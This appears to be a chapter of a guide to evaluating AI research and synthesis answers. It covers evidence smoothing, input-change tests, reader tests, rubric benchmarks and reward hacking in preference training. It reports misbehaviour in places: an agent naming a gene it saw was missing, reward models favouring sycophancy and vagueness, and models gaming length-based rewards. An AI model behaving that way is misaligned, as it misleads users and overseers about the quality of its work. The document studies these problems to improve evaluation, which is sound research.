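Three patterns recurred across systems. One is *unsupported composition*, in which a system combines separate findings into a conclusion that nobody has tested. For example, Gemini's sources showed that self-driving cars can often detect a faked GPS signal by comparing it with motion sensors and laser maps, but they also described failures. Gemini still concluded that such a signal "fundamentally cannot alter the physical reality of the road ahead", which scored 4.

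*Scope expansion* means dropping the conditions under which a result holds. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, also found it in summaries of single papers. Most often, a generic statement replaced a quantified one, as when "most patients in the trial improved" becomes "the drug helps patients". *Premature closure* means using words like "definitively proves" about an open question.

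Smoothing was also more pronounced when the question was which of two approaches was more promising. That wording presupposes that one of them is, and a system justifying a choice may leave out the qualifications.

Length explains little of this. Among reports by the same system, score had a correlation of only 0.12 with length and 0.03 with the number of cited documents. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, but that comparison depends heavily on Gemini, which cited the most. Cutting padding from a report is therefore unlikely to make its conclusions more accurate.

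### What changed when the systems read their sources

Most of the systems rarely opened the pages they cited. Luna worked mainly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, and in 45 of its 65 ResearcherBench reports it opened none of the cited pages. A short excerpt often contains a paper's main result but not its limitations.

To test whether reading the sources would help, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 answer 61 of the questions again. In some runs, they gave the model the full text of the documents it had originally cited. In some, they told it to state the conditions of each result, point out disagreements and avoid conclusive language. The table gives the mean score, with the share of claims scoring 3 or above in brackets.

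| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 1.95 (29%) | 2.54 (61%) |
| Instructions only | 1.88 (26%) | 2.23 (44%) |
| Full documents only | 1.80 (23%) | 2.38 (51%) |
| Both | 1.52 (12%) | 1.78 (25%) |

Neither change alone helped Luna much, but together they more than halved the share of materially smoothed claims for both models. This makes sense because a model can't report a limitation that isn't in its input and may not mention one that is. But the instructions name the same faults that SmoothScore measures, so some of the improvement may come from wording that satisfies the judge.

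One model's original report on how AI systems can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones recommended that protection for old knowledge be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", but the cited papers included successful methods that freeze parts of the model. When the model had both the full documents and the instructions, it recommended either kind of protection, and the score went from 4 to 1.

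Opening pages isn't enough if the system receives only part of them. QUEST opened 74 percent of its cited links on ResearcherBench but still smoothed heavily. When it visits a page, a second model returns only extracts relevant to QUEST's stated purpose for the visit, which may leave out the source's limitations.

### How far people agree with the score

Two of the researchers scored 73 claims using the judge's rubric, without knowing which system had written each claim. They gave the same score 58 percent of the time and were within one point of each other 96 percent of the time. The judge agreed with one of the researchers almost as often, with the same score 56 percent of the time and a score within one point 93 percent of the time.

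The judge and the researcher agreed less on whether a particular claim was at fault. Of the claims the judge scored 3 or higher, the researcher scored only 62 percent that high, and considered the rest acceptable or in need of only a caveat.

The judge also exaggerated the differences between systems. On the 73 claims, the researcher's scores averaged 1.96 for Luna and 2.71 for Gemini, while the judge's averaged 1.71 and 3.04. Two other model judges ranked the three sampled systems in the same order but gave higher scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gave Luna an average of 2.88. A figure like "29 percent of claims are materially smoothed" therefore depends heavily on the judge.

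The sample contained no claims from the Claude models or Sol. OpenAI's models had the best scores and the judge was OpenAI's GPT-5, so it would be worth having people check more claims before relying on the gap between the GPT and Claude systems.

### Evidence the report doesn't cite

SmoothScore covers only the documents a report cites. If a system found only one side of the evidence, its conclusions may match its citations perfectly and still mislead. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, using 200 questions from medical reviews. They scored each study from −1 to 1 for the direction and strength of its evidence, then had two models search the same studies with either the supporting or the opposing ones listed first. The average score of the studies the models read differed by 0.24 between the two orders.

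They also propose a statistical correction, which reduced this difference to 0.15. It requires a fixed set of candidate documents and a record of how likely the system was to choose each one. A reader without these can at least search for evidence against the main conclusion and see whether the report missed anything important.

A single false document can also mislead a research agent. In *DRNOISE*, a 2026 benchmark of misleading evidence, an agent using GPT-5.4 answered 12 of 100 questions correctly when one document directly stated a false answer. A general instruction to verify evidence raised this to 28. If the agent's report cites the false document and none that contradict it, comparing the report with its citations won't reveal the error.

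### Changing the evidence

Another way to test a conclusion is to change the sources and see whether the conclusion changes with them. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2024) tried this with models up to GPT-4. It used film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, whose staff sum up the critics' opinions of each film, and clinical trials from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical treatments.

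For films, researchers used a small language model to score how positive each summary was and compared the scores with the percentage of critics who liked the film. The correlation was 0.84 for the staff's summaries and 0.90 for GPT-4's. For medicine, they used a classifier to judge whether each summary reported a significant effect. The classifier's result matched the review's statistical analysis for 69 percent of the human summaries and 64 percent of GPT-4's. Some of the mismatches are probably due to classifier errors.

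GPT-4 did well on these unaltered sources. The researchers then changed them in two ways:

- **Order:** they shuffled the reviews or trials, which shouldn't affect the conclusion. Most models' summaries became more or less positive with the order, or switched between reporting an effect and no effect. GPT-4 was among the steadier ones.
- **Mix:** for films with mixed reviews, they deleted between 10 and 100 percent of the positive reviews, then did the same with the negative ones. For medicine, they took 139 reviews with conflicting trials and removed enough trials to reverse the statistical result.

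The models generally responded too little to changes in the mix of inputs, and the film reviews had to become much more positive or negative before the summaries did. GPT-4's correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.68, and its accuracy on the medical reviews fell from 64 to 53 percent. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised the original summaries in training. GPT-4 could therefore have reproduced the critical reception of a famous film without using the reviews it was given.

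As a remedy, they had each model write five different summaries, used a separate model to estimate the expected result from the sources, and chose the summary that best matched it. This raised the film correlation from 0.78 to 0.88 for PRIMERA, a summarisation model, and from 0.90 to 0.92 for GPT-4, which had less room to improve. The remedy works only when the right conclusion can be reduced to a number or a yes or no, which is rarely possible for policy questions.

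### Newer tests of the same kind

Later work suggests that models newer than GPT-4 still have these problems. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash sets of three news articles about abortion, one for, one against and one neutral, in every possible order. Gemini's overviews were closer in meaning to whichever article came first. Ma measured similarity to the articles, so the result doesn't show that the overall conclusion changed.

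Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, 2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked them whether each treatment raised, lowered or didn't change an outcome. The best model agreed with the reviewers 62 percent of the time. The models were less accurate when fewer of the individual studies agreed with the review's conclusion, which is when synthesis matters most.

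In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) extended the input test to agents that analyse biological data. For each question, they made versions of the data in which the evidence was intact, missing or reversed, and used a statistic to confirm that each edit had worked. An agent earned credit for a correct answer only if it also changed or qualified that answer when the evidence was missing, and followed the evidence when it was reversed.

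Agents based on Claude models answered 95 percent of the 18 main questions correctly, but only 41 percent under this stricter rule. They could answer 83 percent of the questions without any data. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene it needed was missing from the data and named it anyway because it was "the only option left". The original benchmark counted this answer as correct.

On ten of the questions, the agents followed reversed evidence in 58 percent of runs. When Zhang and Li hid the names of the genes, that rose to 93 percent, apparently because the agents could no longer rely on what they already knew about the genes. Input tests are therefore easier to interpret when the names are fictional, although this result comes from analysing data, which is a different task from summarising documents.

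A smaller edit can test whether a model used the source it cites. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that up to 57 percent of citations could be attached afterwards to a passage that merely looked suitable. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with small models, copying four words from a model's answer into a passage it hadn't cited and asking the question again. In one example, a model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film. After the edit, it cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still available. One untrained baseline model moved its citation in 9 to 15 percent of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions and in 3 percent on a set from the wider web.

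Khan and Bhuyan also show why such tests need an unedited comparison. In one version, the researchers altered passages that the model already cited for another sentence, so the citation rate before the edit was 100 percent. After the edit, it was 79 to 90 percent, which would look alarming without that comparison.

An answer can also follow the evidence too readily. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, took reports of real trials and replaced the treatments with made-up words, unrelated medicines, household objects or poisons. Nine models mostly accepted the results, even for mustard gas, whereas a careful doctor would have questioned the source. When the prompt encouraged scepticism, each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was still less than 13 percentage points higher for the replacements than for the real treatments.

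### Changing the bus sources

The bus question suits an input test because its figures are invented. The evaluator changes one thing at a time and keeps the question the same.

| Change to the sources | What the new answer should contain |
|---|---|
| None, or a different order | The same advice |
| The grant is $0 | Each bus only breaks even over its life, so there is no financial reason to order now |
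| The grant is $75,000 | A payback time of nine years, with the same advice |
| The saving is $50,000 a year | A payback time of three years with the grant and six without, so the purchase pays either way |
| The saving is $25 million a year | A warning that the figure must be wrong |

Setting the grant to zero should reverse the advice. If the answer is still that the town should order by 30 June because the purchase will then pay for itself, the advice can't have come from Source 3. The smaller grant tests whether the model recalculated, because the advice alone would look right whether or not it did. It is best to run each version several times.

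This test and SmoothScore catch different faults. "Electric buses pay for themselves in six years" could pass the input test, because a model that uses the sources would write "twelve years" if they no longer included the grant. The original sentence would still be smoothed, because it omits that the six-year figure depends on the grant. Conversely, a model might repeat a carefully qualified conclusion from its training, whatever the sources contain. SmoothScore would not detect this as long as the conclusion matched the citations.

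### The cost of caution

A model can most easily avoid smoothing by drawing no conclusions. In sentence 10 of the bus answer, the model advises the town to weigh its options carefully, which gives SmoothScore no conclusion to check. An answer made up of such sentences would have no smoothed claims, but it wouldn't help the councillor, and it would stay the same however the evaluator changed the grant.

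DeYoung and colleagues' cautious remedy left many medical reviews without a summary. They let the system withhold one if none of the candidates matched the expected result, which happened in 45 percent of cases with GPT-4. Accuracy on the remaining reviews was still 64 percent, although another measure, which gives equal weight to both kinds of result, improved slightly.

A system can lower its smoothing score without saying much less. When Luna and Sonnet 5 had both the full documents and the instructions, their reports contained about a tenth fewer conclusions than before, but the share with serious smoothing fell by more than half. Evaluators should report the number of conclusions alongside the smoothing score, because a system could get the same score by dropping most of its conclusions.

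Hedging words are also a poor guide to which claims are doubtful. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75 percent of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40 percent of the time.

A useful qualification states what the conclusion depends on. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of choosing between two scholarship candidates when nobody has specified the criterion. A model can answer that the committee should choose candidate A if the scholarship rewards academic merit and candidate B if it is for financial need. The committee still has to choose, but it knows it must first decide what the scholarship is for.

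Sentence 8 of the bus answer does the same for the councillor by connecting the purchase to the deadline. The deletion test can distinguish this kind of qualification from a stock caveat. The councillor loses nothing if an editor cuts "results may vary", but might order too late without "if the town orders by 30 June".

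## Scoring the answer as a whole

An answer about the buses could contain only well-supported claims, including a real inference, and still leave out the grant's deadline, which the councillor needs to know. Checks on single claims would miss the omission because they only examine what the answer contains. Evaluators score the whole answer either by testing what a reader learns from it or by rating it against a rubric.

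### Testing what a reader learns

In a reader test, someone writes questions from expert material, and a person or a model answers them using only the text under evaluation. The score is the share of correct answers. ProxyQA (Tan et al., 2024) used an earlier form of this test, in which a model reads another model's text on a broad topic and then answers narrower questions about that topic.

Dong, You and colleagues (2026), in *Super Research*, applied the idea to very large research tasks. Their benchmark has 300 questions in ten fields, which models drafted and experts screened. For each question, models and experts together produced a reference report, typically from about 600 web pages. They also built a graph that connects facts to insights and insights to broad conclusions. A model then wrote an exam from this material, with multiple-choice, true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions.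 To grade a system's report, a second model takes the exam with nothing but that report:

report utility = 100 × correct answers / questions

None of the 12 systems did well. Sonar Deep Research, from the search company Perplexity, had the highest score at 26.5, while OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored 13.7. Dong and colleagues think OpenAI's reports were safe, general summaries without the detail that experts need. But an open question allows many good reports, and the exam covers only what one reference report contains, so a sound report that takes a different direction will lose marks.

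Their second measure, logical consistency, covers only the broad conclusions. A conclusion counts as found if the tested report contains it. It counts as supported if other points in the report also connect it to at least one fact.

logical consistency = 100 × (supported / found) × (found / all in the graph)

The number of conclusions found cancels out of the score. Suppose the graph has 20 conclusions, the report contains 8 of them, and 6 of those are supported. The score is 6/8 × 8/20 = 6/20, or 30 percent.

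In the published results, the support requirement made almost no difference. Every system's logical consistency score was within one point of the plain share of reference conclusions in its reports. For Gemini Deep Research, the two figures were 22.9 and 22.7. The low scores mostly reflect the absence of the reference conclusions from the reports, though Dong and colleagues interpret them as evidence of a reasoning bottleneck.

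Scores tied to specific content respond better to small changes than a judge's general impression does. Dong and colleagues took 120 reports, removed one to three facts or insights from each, and separately added one to three relevant facts. The graph-based scores moved in the right direction in 57 to 80 percent of cases, while a model judge's ratings did so in only 15 to 22 percent. The comparison somewhat favours the graph-based scores, because the added facts came from the graph.

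### Checklists from expert surveys

In *DeepSynth-Eval*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used checklists instead of exams. They started with 96 published survey papers, mostly in computer science, and gave the models the works each survey cites so that search skill wouldn't affect the result. The checklists average about 200 items, nearly two thirds of which cover content that a good survey should include, such as important methods and datasets.

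The other items are about how the answer is organised. Experts can reasonably organise the same literature in different ways, so the prompt specifies the scheme that the original survey used. In one prompt, for example, the model has to sort methods for efficient reasoning into three named categories, and the checklist includes whether each method is in the right one.

A model judge gives each item 1 point if the report covers it correctly, 0 if the report leaves it out and −1 if the report gets it wrong. The items form groups, and each group has a threshold for full marks:

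group score = min(1, points / threshold)

Suppose a group lists ten methods and has a threshold of eight. A report that describes seven correctly and one incorrectly has six points, so it scores 6/8, or 75 percent. Eight correct descriptions earn full marks, and describing all ten earns nothing extra.

The original surveys scored 96.1 percent, which suggests that the judge can detect the items when they are present. GPT-5.2 scored only 28.3 percent when it wrote the survey in one pass, and 33.3 percent when it first planned the survey, then read selected papers in full and wrote one section at a time. The best result on all 96 tasks was 35.5 percent, from Qwen3-235B with the second method. About 93 percent of the items it mentioned were correct, so its low score comes mainly from omissions.

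A checklist like this finds omissions better than it detects synthesis. A model can earn many of the points by restating facts from single papers. The prompt also supplies the organising scheme, and devising that scheme was part of the work of writing the survey. To measure synthesis, an evaluator should include items that no single source states and score them separately.

### Three questions about the buses

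The result of a reader test also depends on the reader. Suppose an evaluator writes three questions about the buses and tries them on two versions of the answer, one complete and one without sentences 7 and 8.

| Question | Correct answer | Complete answer | Without sentences 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more does an electric bus cost to buy? | $300,000 | Stated | Stated |
| How soon does the town recover the extra cost with the grant? | In six years | Stated | Not stated, but derivable |
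| Should the town wait until July to order? | No | Follows directly from sentence 8 | Not stated, but derivable |
| **Score, literal reader** | | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| **Score, careful reader** | | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The literal reader uses only the advice and figures stated in the text. The careful reader also works out the payback time and sees that an order in July would miss the grant. A strong model does this arithmetic easily, so if it is the reader, the test may not detect that the synthesis is missing.

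Dong and colleagues deal with this by telling their model to use only information explicitly stated in the report. It is safer to also make the reader quote the sentence that contains each answer, since the shorter version has no six-year payback to quote. If the aim is to test whether the answer helps councillors, the best readers are people with similar knowledge and limited time.

Padding doesn't change the number of correct answers, so the evaluator should also record how long people take. Including a question that the sources can't answer helps too, such as whether residents will welcome the buses. Sentence 9 would lead a trusting reader to reply "yes", when the right reply is that the sources don't cover it. The evaluator should also try the questions on a reader who has seen no answer, because some may be easy to guess or already familiar.

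### How rubrics define depth and insight

One rubric can cover many topics, whereas a reader test needs new questions for each. But in *JudgmentBench*, rubrics did poorly at separating strong legal answers from weaker ones, so the criteria need careful checking, also because criteria with similar names can measure very different things.

*MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark from the MiroMind team, uses "insight" for analytical observations that aren't obvious and do more than collect information. The nearest equivalent in *DEER* is "analytical soundness", which requires correct calculations, suitable methods and an argument without gaps.

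Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, define depth as how far a report follows a chain of related facts. They built the chains by following links between Wikipedia articles, up to three links from the starting topic. Breadth is how well the report covers ten different directions from that topic, and the two combine as follows:

overall coverage = √(breadth × depth)

A report that scores 36 percent on one measure and 64 percent on the other gets 48, slightly less than the ordinary average of 50, so a weakness in either lowers the total. A report could earn full marks for this kind of depth by restating Wikipedia, so its score isn't comparable with a rating for insight.

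Benchmarks try to keep length out of the score in several ways. *DeepSynth-Eval* limits the credit for each group of items. *HiEviDR-Bench* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes redundancy and information density a separate criterion. The coverage score in *Super Research* gives conclusions more weight than facts. A fact has a weight of 1, and any other point weighs one more than the heaviest point directly beneath it in the graph.

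In the bus answer, the three facts weigh 1 each, and sentences 7 and 8, which follow from them, weigh 2 each. An answer with only the facts would score 3/7, or 43 percent. Without weights it would score 3/5, or 60 percent. Repeating the price wouldn't raise either score, but a longer answer could still score higher by adding more facts from the graph.

### What separates one system from another

In *MiroEval*, a model chooses criteria and weights for each task, and a judge scores the report on each criterion. The table shows the lowest and highest average scores, out of 100, among 13 systems on 70 text-only tasks.

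| Sub-score | Lowest | Highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight | 54.8 | 80.3 | 25.5 |
| Specificity | 48.1 | 71.7 | 23.6 |
| Coverage | 61.2 | 80.6 | 19.4 |
| Following instructions | 67.9 | 84.7 | 16.8 |
| Clarity | 64.7 | 81.0 | 16.3 |

Scores differed most between systems on insight, with specificity close behind. Specificity was also the lowest sub-score for all 13 systems. OpenAI Deep Research, for example, scored 78.2 for coverage and 69.1 for specificity. The MiroMind team concludes that systems find the relevant topics but don't supply enough detailed evidence. That conclusion is uncertain because the team also calls this sub-score "query specification" in a table caption, so it may measure how well a report meets the criteria written for its task.

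MiroMind's own system had the highest insight score and ranked first overall. MiroMind modelled 65 of the benchmark's 100 tasks on queries from tests of its product, which may have given its system an advantage. Still, people's rankings of the systems closely matched the benchmark's, with a Kendall correlation of 0.91.

A high insight score doesn't mean the insights have support. Kimi-K2.5 had the second-highest score, 79.8, but on average only 65.4 percent of its checkable statements were correct, the third-lowest figure. *MiroEval* also measures how well a report's main conclusions match the record of the system's research. Kimi scored 46.8 out of 100 on this, and even the best system scored 63.3.

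### High report scores with weak evidence

*HiEviDR-Bench* makes this gap easier to see. It has 2,000 questions, each with a graph that leads from evidence through intermediate claims to an answer. A report can earn up to 20 points for each of five parts. The ranges below cover 16 models, each tested with a single search and with repeated searches, on questions from Wikipedia and from research papers.

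| Part | Points out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Report quality | 17.5–19.8 |
| Finding and using the right evidence | 5.1–9.9 |
| Citations | 1.8–9.2 |
| Intermediate claims | 1.3–5.4 |
| Answer | 0.3–2.9 |

Some of this decline comes from the scoring rules. A report earns points for citations only if it cites relevant evidence, and for claims only if that evidence supports them. It earns points for its answer only if its evidence supports every required claim. A report that fails at one stage scores zero on all later stages.

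Depending on the model, 3.8 to 11.5 percent of reports reached the answer stage. Even if every report that passed got perfect marks, a pass rate of 11.5 percent would give an average of only 2.3 points across all reports. The 2.9 in the table is for Wikipedia questions alone. A report that reached the right answer by another route would get no points, so the low scores don't show that most answers were wrong.

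The evidence part has no such rule, however, and no model got half marks on it. The scoring alone therefore doesn't explain the gap between report quality and use of evidence.

The report-quality rubric covers depth of analysis and evidential support, yet the judge gave nearly everything close to full marks. With a single search, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 19.62 on questions from research papers, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.69. (The printed formula can't give more than 4 points, so Sun and colleagues must have calculated these scores differently.) A judge that rates a report from its appearance can detect citations and a flowing argument, but it can't determine whether the right evidence is behind them, and adding words like "depth" and "support" to the rubric doesn't give it the information it needs to do so.

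More detailed criteria alone don't solve the problem either. *DEER* compared five model judges' scores for 45 reports with experts' ratings. The average correlation with the experts was 0.63 when the judges gave a general impression and 0.64 when they used a rubric of 101 specific items. It rose to 0.73 when they also had an expert's notes on what a good report on that topic must contain. Much like exam questions, these notes give the judge knowledge of the subject that a general rubric lacks.

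An evaluator can audit a rubric the same way they would audit a model judge, by scoring altered copies of an answer. If removing sentences 7 and 8 from the bus answer hardly changes its score, the rubric isn't measuring synthesis, whatever its criteria are called.

### What length predicts

Longer reports should cover more of a topic because they have room for more facts. *DRBench Pro* tests this with 144 tasks and about 44,000 criteria, each about a relationship between two linked Wikipedia articles. Seven of its 16 systems used the same search tools and research budget. Among these, coverage rose with length, apart from one tie, from 32.0 percent in about 630 words for Gemma 4 31B to 47.9 percent in about 2,300 words for Qwen3.8 Max.

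Among the other nine systems, average length was only weakly correlated with coverage score (rank correlation of about 0.28). Grok 4.5 covered 51.0 percent in about 1,730 words, while Sonar Deep Research covered 46.1 percent in about 8,990.

Huang and colleagues then asked the first seven models to repeat 24 of the tasks in 1,200 words. Qwen3.8 Max cut its reports by nearly half, and its coverage fell from 49.1 to 43.3 percent. Qwen3.7 Plus wrote about a third more than before and covered slightly less. The gap between the best and worst models narrowed from 17 points to 11, which suggests that length explains some, but not most, of the difference. The models' average lengths still ranged from about 1,040 to 1,500 words.

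Experts also cared about more than the number of points covered. Three of them rated 72 of the reports, and their overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.60 with a count of the criteria met and 0.83 with the score that combines breadth and depth.

Covering more material doesn't guarantee better analysis. *DEER* scores reports on information sufficiency, which depends partly on the number of claims, citations and references, so it probably favours longer reports. The deep research version of Qwen3-235B had the highest sufficiency score, 7.9 out of 10, but scored only 4.8 for analytical soundness. With extra reasoning and no search, the same model scored 3.9 for sufficiency and 5.3 for soundness.

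Sound analysis doesn't guarantee good evidence either. GPT-5.2 with reasoning and no search scored highest for soundness, at 6.2, but only 2.1 for information integrity, which depends on whether reliable sources support the claims. An evaluator who looked only at the average across dimensions would miss both problems.

### Choosing a test

The best test depends on what the person asking wants to do with the answer.

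| Kind of answer | First test | Second test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answer | Compare it with a minimal sufficient answer | Check the fact against a source | Writing one reference answer per question |
| Advice | Reader test, with questions about the decision | Deletion test | Someone who knows the subject to write the questions, and readers' time |
| Summary of evidence | Compare each main conclusion with all the sources, as SmoothScore does | Change the sources and ask again | Reading every source, or many model calls, plus several new answers |
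| Long report | Exam or checklist from expert material | Check support for the main conclusions | Experts' time to prepare the material, then model fees for each report |

For long reports, preparing an exam or checklist usually takes more work than scoring with it. In *DeepSynth-Eval*, models drafted 322 tasks, and six experts kept only 96 after two rounds of checking and editing. Scoring a report in *DEER* cost between $0.50 and $1 in model fees. An exam or checklist is therefore worth preparing to compare many systems on the same questions, but rarely to judge a single report.

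Someone with only one report to judge can write down three or four questions that it has to answer, then look for the answers. They should write the questions before reading the report, because fluent writing can make a report seem complete even when it leaves out important topics.

A rubric isn't the first choice for any of these cases, but it is useful for comparing clarity and organisation across many reports. A rubric that has passed an audit with altered copies can also help with long reports when nobody has time to write an exam.

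### When two tests disagree

Averaging the results of two tests hides the reason they disagree. It is better to find the question or passage responsible.

If a report does well on a rubric but badly on a reader test, the evaluator should look at the questions that readers got wrong. The report has failed if those questions cover something the person asking needs. If they cover details outside the request, the test is flawed, and the evaluator should remove those questions and score the report again.

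A failed check for support should override a good result on a reader test. Suppose an answer says that electric buses pay for themselves in six years but leaves out the conditions this depends on. A councillor who read it could still give the expected reply to a question about the payback time. The test would reveal the error only if it included a question about what the six years depend on, so the evaluator should correct the answer and add that question.

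If readers do worse after an editor cuts a sentence as filler, the editor should put it back, even if an expert would find it obvious.

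## What happens when models are trained on these scores

Developers also use scores like these to train models. Training changes a model in whatever ways raise its score, and some of those changes make the score a worse guide to quality. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and the best-studied example is models writing longer answers because they score higher.

### How training comes to reward length

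Training on human preferences has two stages. In the first, developers collect pairs of answers in which people have chosen the better one, and train a *reward model* to give answers scores that predict those choices. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted odds that people prefer the first answer to the second.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

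Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced how length bias grows along the way:

1. **People choose the longer answer slightly more often.** In the three datasets they studied, it won 56 to 63 percent of the time.
2. **The reward model exaggerates this.** Most pairs were hard for it to learn from, and length was an easy cue. Where its predictions were confident, they mostly favoured the longer answer, even when people had chosen the shorter one. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.55 to 0.72.
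3. **The language model writes more.** Longer answers earn more reward, so training makes them more likely. On one dataset the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

### What a reward for length alone achieved

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With a target of 120 tokens, a 90-token answer scores 0.75 whatever it contains. The table shows how often each trained model beat the same model before reinforcement learning, so 50 percent would mean no improvement. For the last column, the researchers skipped reinforcement learning and took the longest of eight answers from the original model.

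| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | Votes on technical answers | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | Pairs generated by a model | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length-only reward reproduced three quarters of the gain on WebGPT and all of it on the other two. The judges were language models standing in for human raters, and they may have favoured length too. But length alone can't explain the results, because the longest-of-eight answers on WebGPT were longer than those from the length-only reward (141 tokens against 118) and won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting discouraged repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Without that penalty, the win rate fell to 53 percent on WebGPT and 51 percent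 on RLCD.

These experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and reward models have changed since. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured verbose answers, while state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalise them.

### Flattery, fluff and fog

Reward models also give too much weight to cues other than length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five cues: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness.

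The researchers needed pairs of answers that differed in only one of these features. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites, rather than using the original, so that both versions would have any side effects of rewriting. They made 100 pairs for each feature and had three people judge each pair. Four reward models and three general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, also judged the pairs.

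On average, the models disagreed with most of the human judges on 39.4 percent of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed more than half the time. They chose the longer answer in 60.1 percent of pairs, compared with 33.7 percent for people. They chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5 percent of pairs, compared with 20.9 percent for people. Their choices on lists were much closer to people's. The general-purpose models chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

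The vagueness result matters most for detecting filler. In one pair of answers about research on clarification questions, people preferred the one that explained a few methods in some technical depth. The reward models gave a higher score to the other, which mentioned many broad topics and explained none. A language model trained on that preference would learn to list topics without explaining them.

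Part of the cause was in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, people chose that answer 65.5 percent of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4 percent. On the rewritten pairs, however, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices, so the models relied on features that people slightly disliked.

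To correct this, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the answer people had rejected, and left the preferred answer unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these counterexamples per feature, sometimes mixed with ordinary examples. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Choosing the answer with the feature | Disagreement with people |
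|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell to 32.5 percent, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. With only 100 pairs per feature, the improvements in agreement were statistically clear only for vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose slightly for sycophancy and lists, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to overcorrection, because the reward models hadn't favoured those features more than people did.

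The length pairs also show how hard it is to isolate padding. In a published example about the benefits of exercise, the longer version adds types of exercise and a duration of 30 minutes a day, which some readers would find useful. Training a reward model to reject such additions may teach it to reject detail as well as filler.

### Where the "AI style" arises

Preference training is one part of *post-training*, which turns a model trained on large amounts of text into an assistant. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after post-training. Each pair of models continued the same human-written openings from news articles, essays and three other kinds of text. They kept only continuations within 20 percent of the human original's length, so length can't explain the differences between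 the models.

Pangram, the most accurate AI detector tested, flagged 9.2 percent of the texts from the original models and 98.5 percent of those from the post-trained ones. The two kinds of model received prompts in different formats, which explains some of the gap. When three pairs of models received identical prompts, Pangram still flagged the post-trained models' texts 31 to 90 percentage points more often.

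The researchers then looked for the style inside the models. They averaged each model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it writes, and subtracted the original model's average from the post-trained model's. The difference gives a direction, and they removed the part of the activations along that direction while the post-trained model wrote. Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 points for seven of 11 models, but by only about 6 points for two others, OLMo 3 and Tulu 3. In a separate check on four models, removing random directions lowered the rate by at most 1.6 points.

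The altered models wrote more directly, with less formatting and fewer polished phrases. But a model judge rated their text somewhat less fluent and relevant than the unaltered post-trained models' text, so the direction contains more than style. The study also can't identify which part of post-training is responsible. It could be the example answers, the preferences, the safety training or the chat format.

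### What it costs to correct for length

The simplest remedy is to subtract something from the reward for every token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with this rule:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × tokens / 100

With the length penalty λ set to 8, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent and the model's average stated confidence rose from 80 to 84 percent. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have considered the penalty a success. The same training without a penalty didn't change trivia accuracy or confidence. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words.

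In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, a length penalty stopped training from working on two of the three datasets. On the third, it shortened answers from 94 tokens to 72, but the shorter answers won only 44 percent of comparisons with answers from ordinary training.

A penalty or bonus can also affect answers it doesn't apply to. Many training methods generate several answers to a prompt and encourage those that score above the group's average. Suppose three answers score 8, 7 and 5. The average is 6.7, so training encourages the first two. If the third gets a 2-point bonus for being short, the average rises to 7.3, and training discourages the second answer even though its score is still 7.

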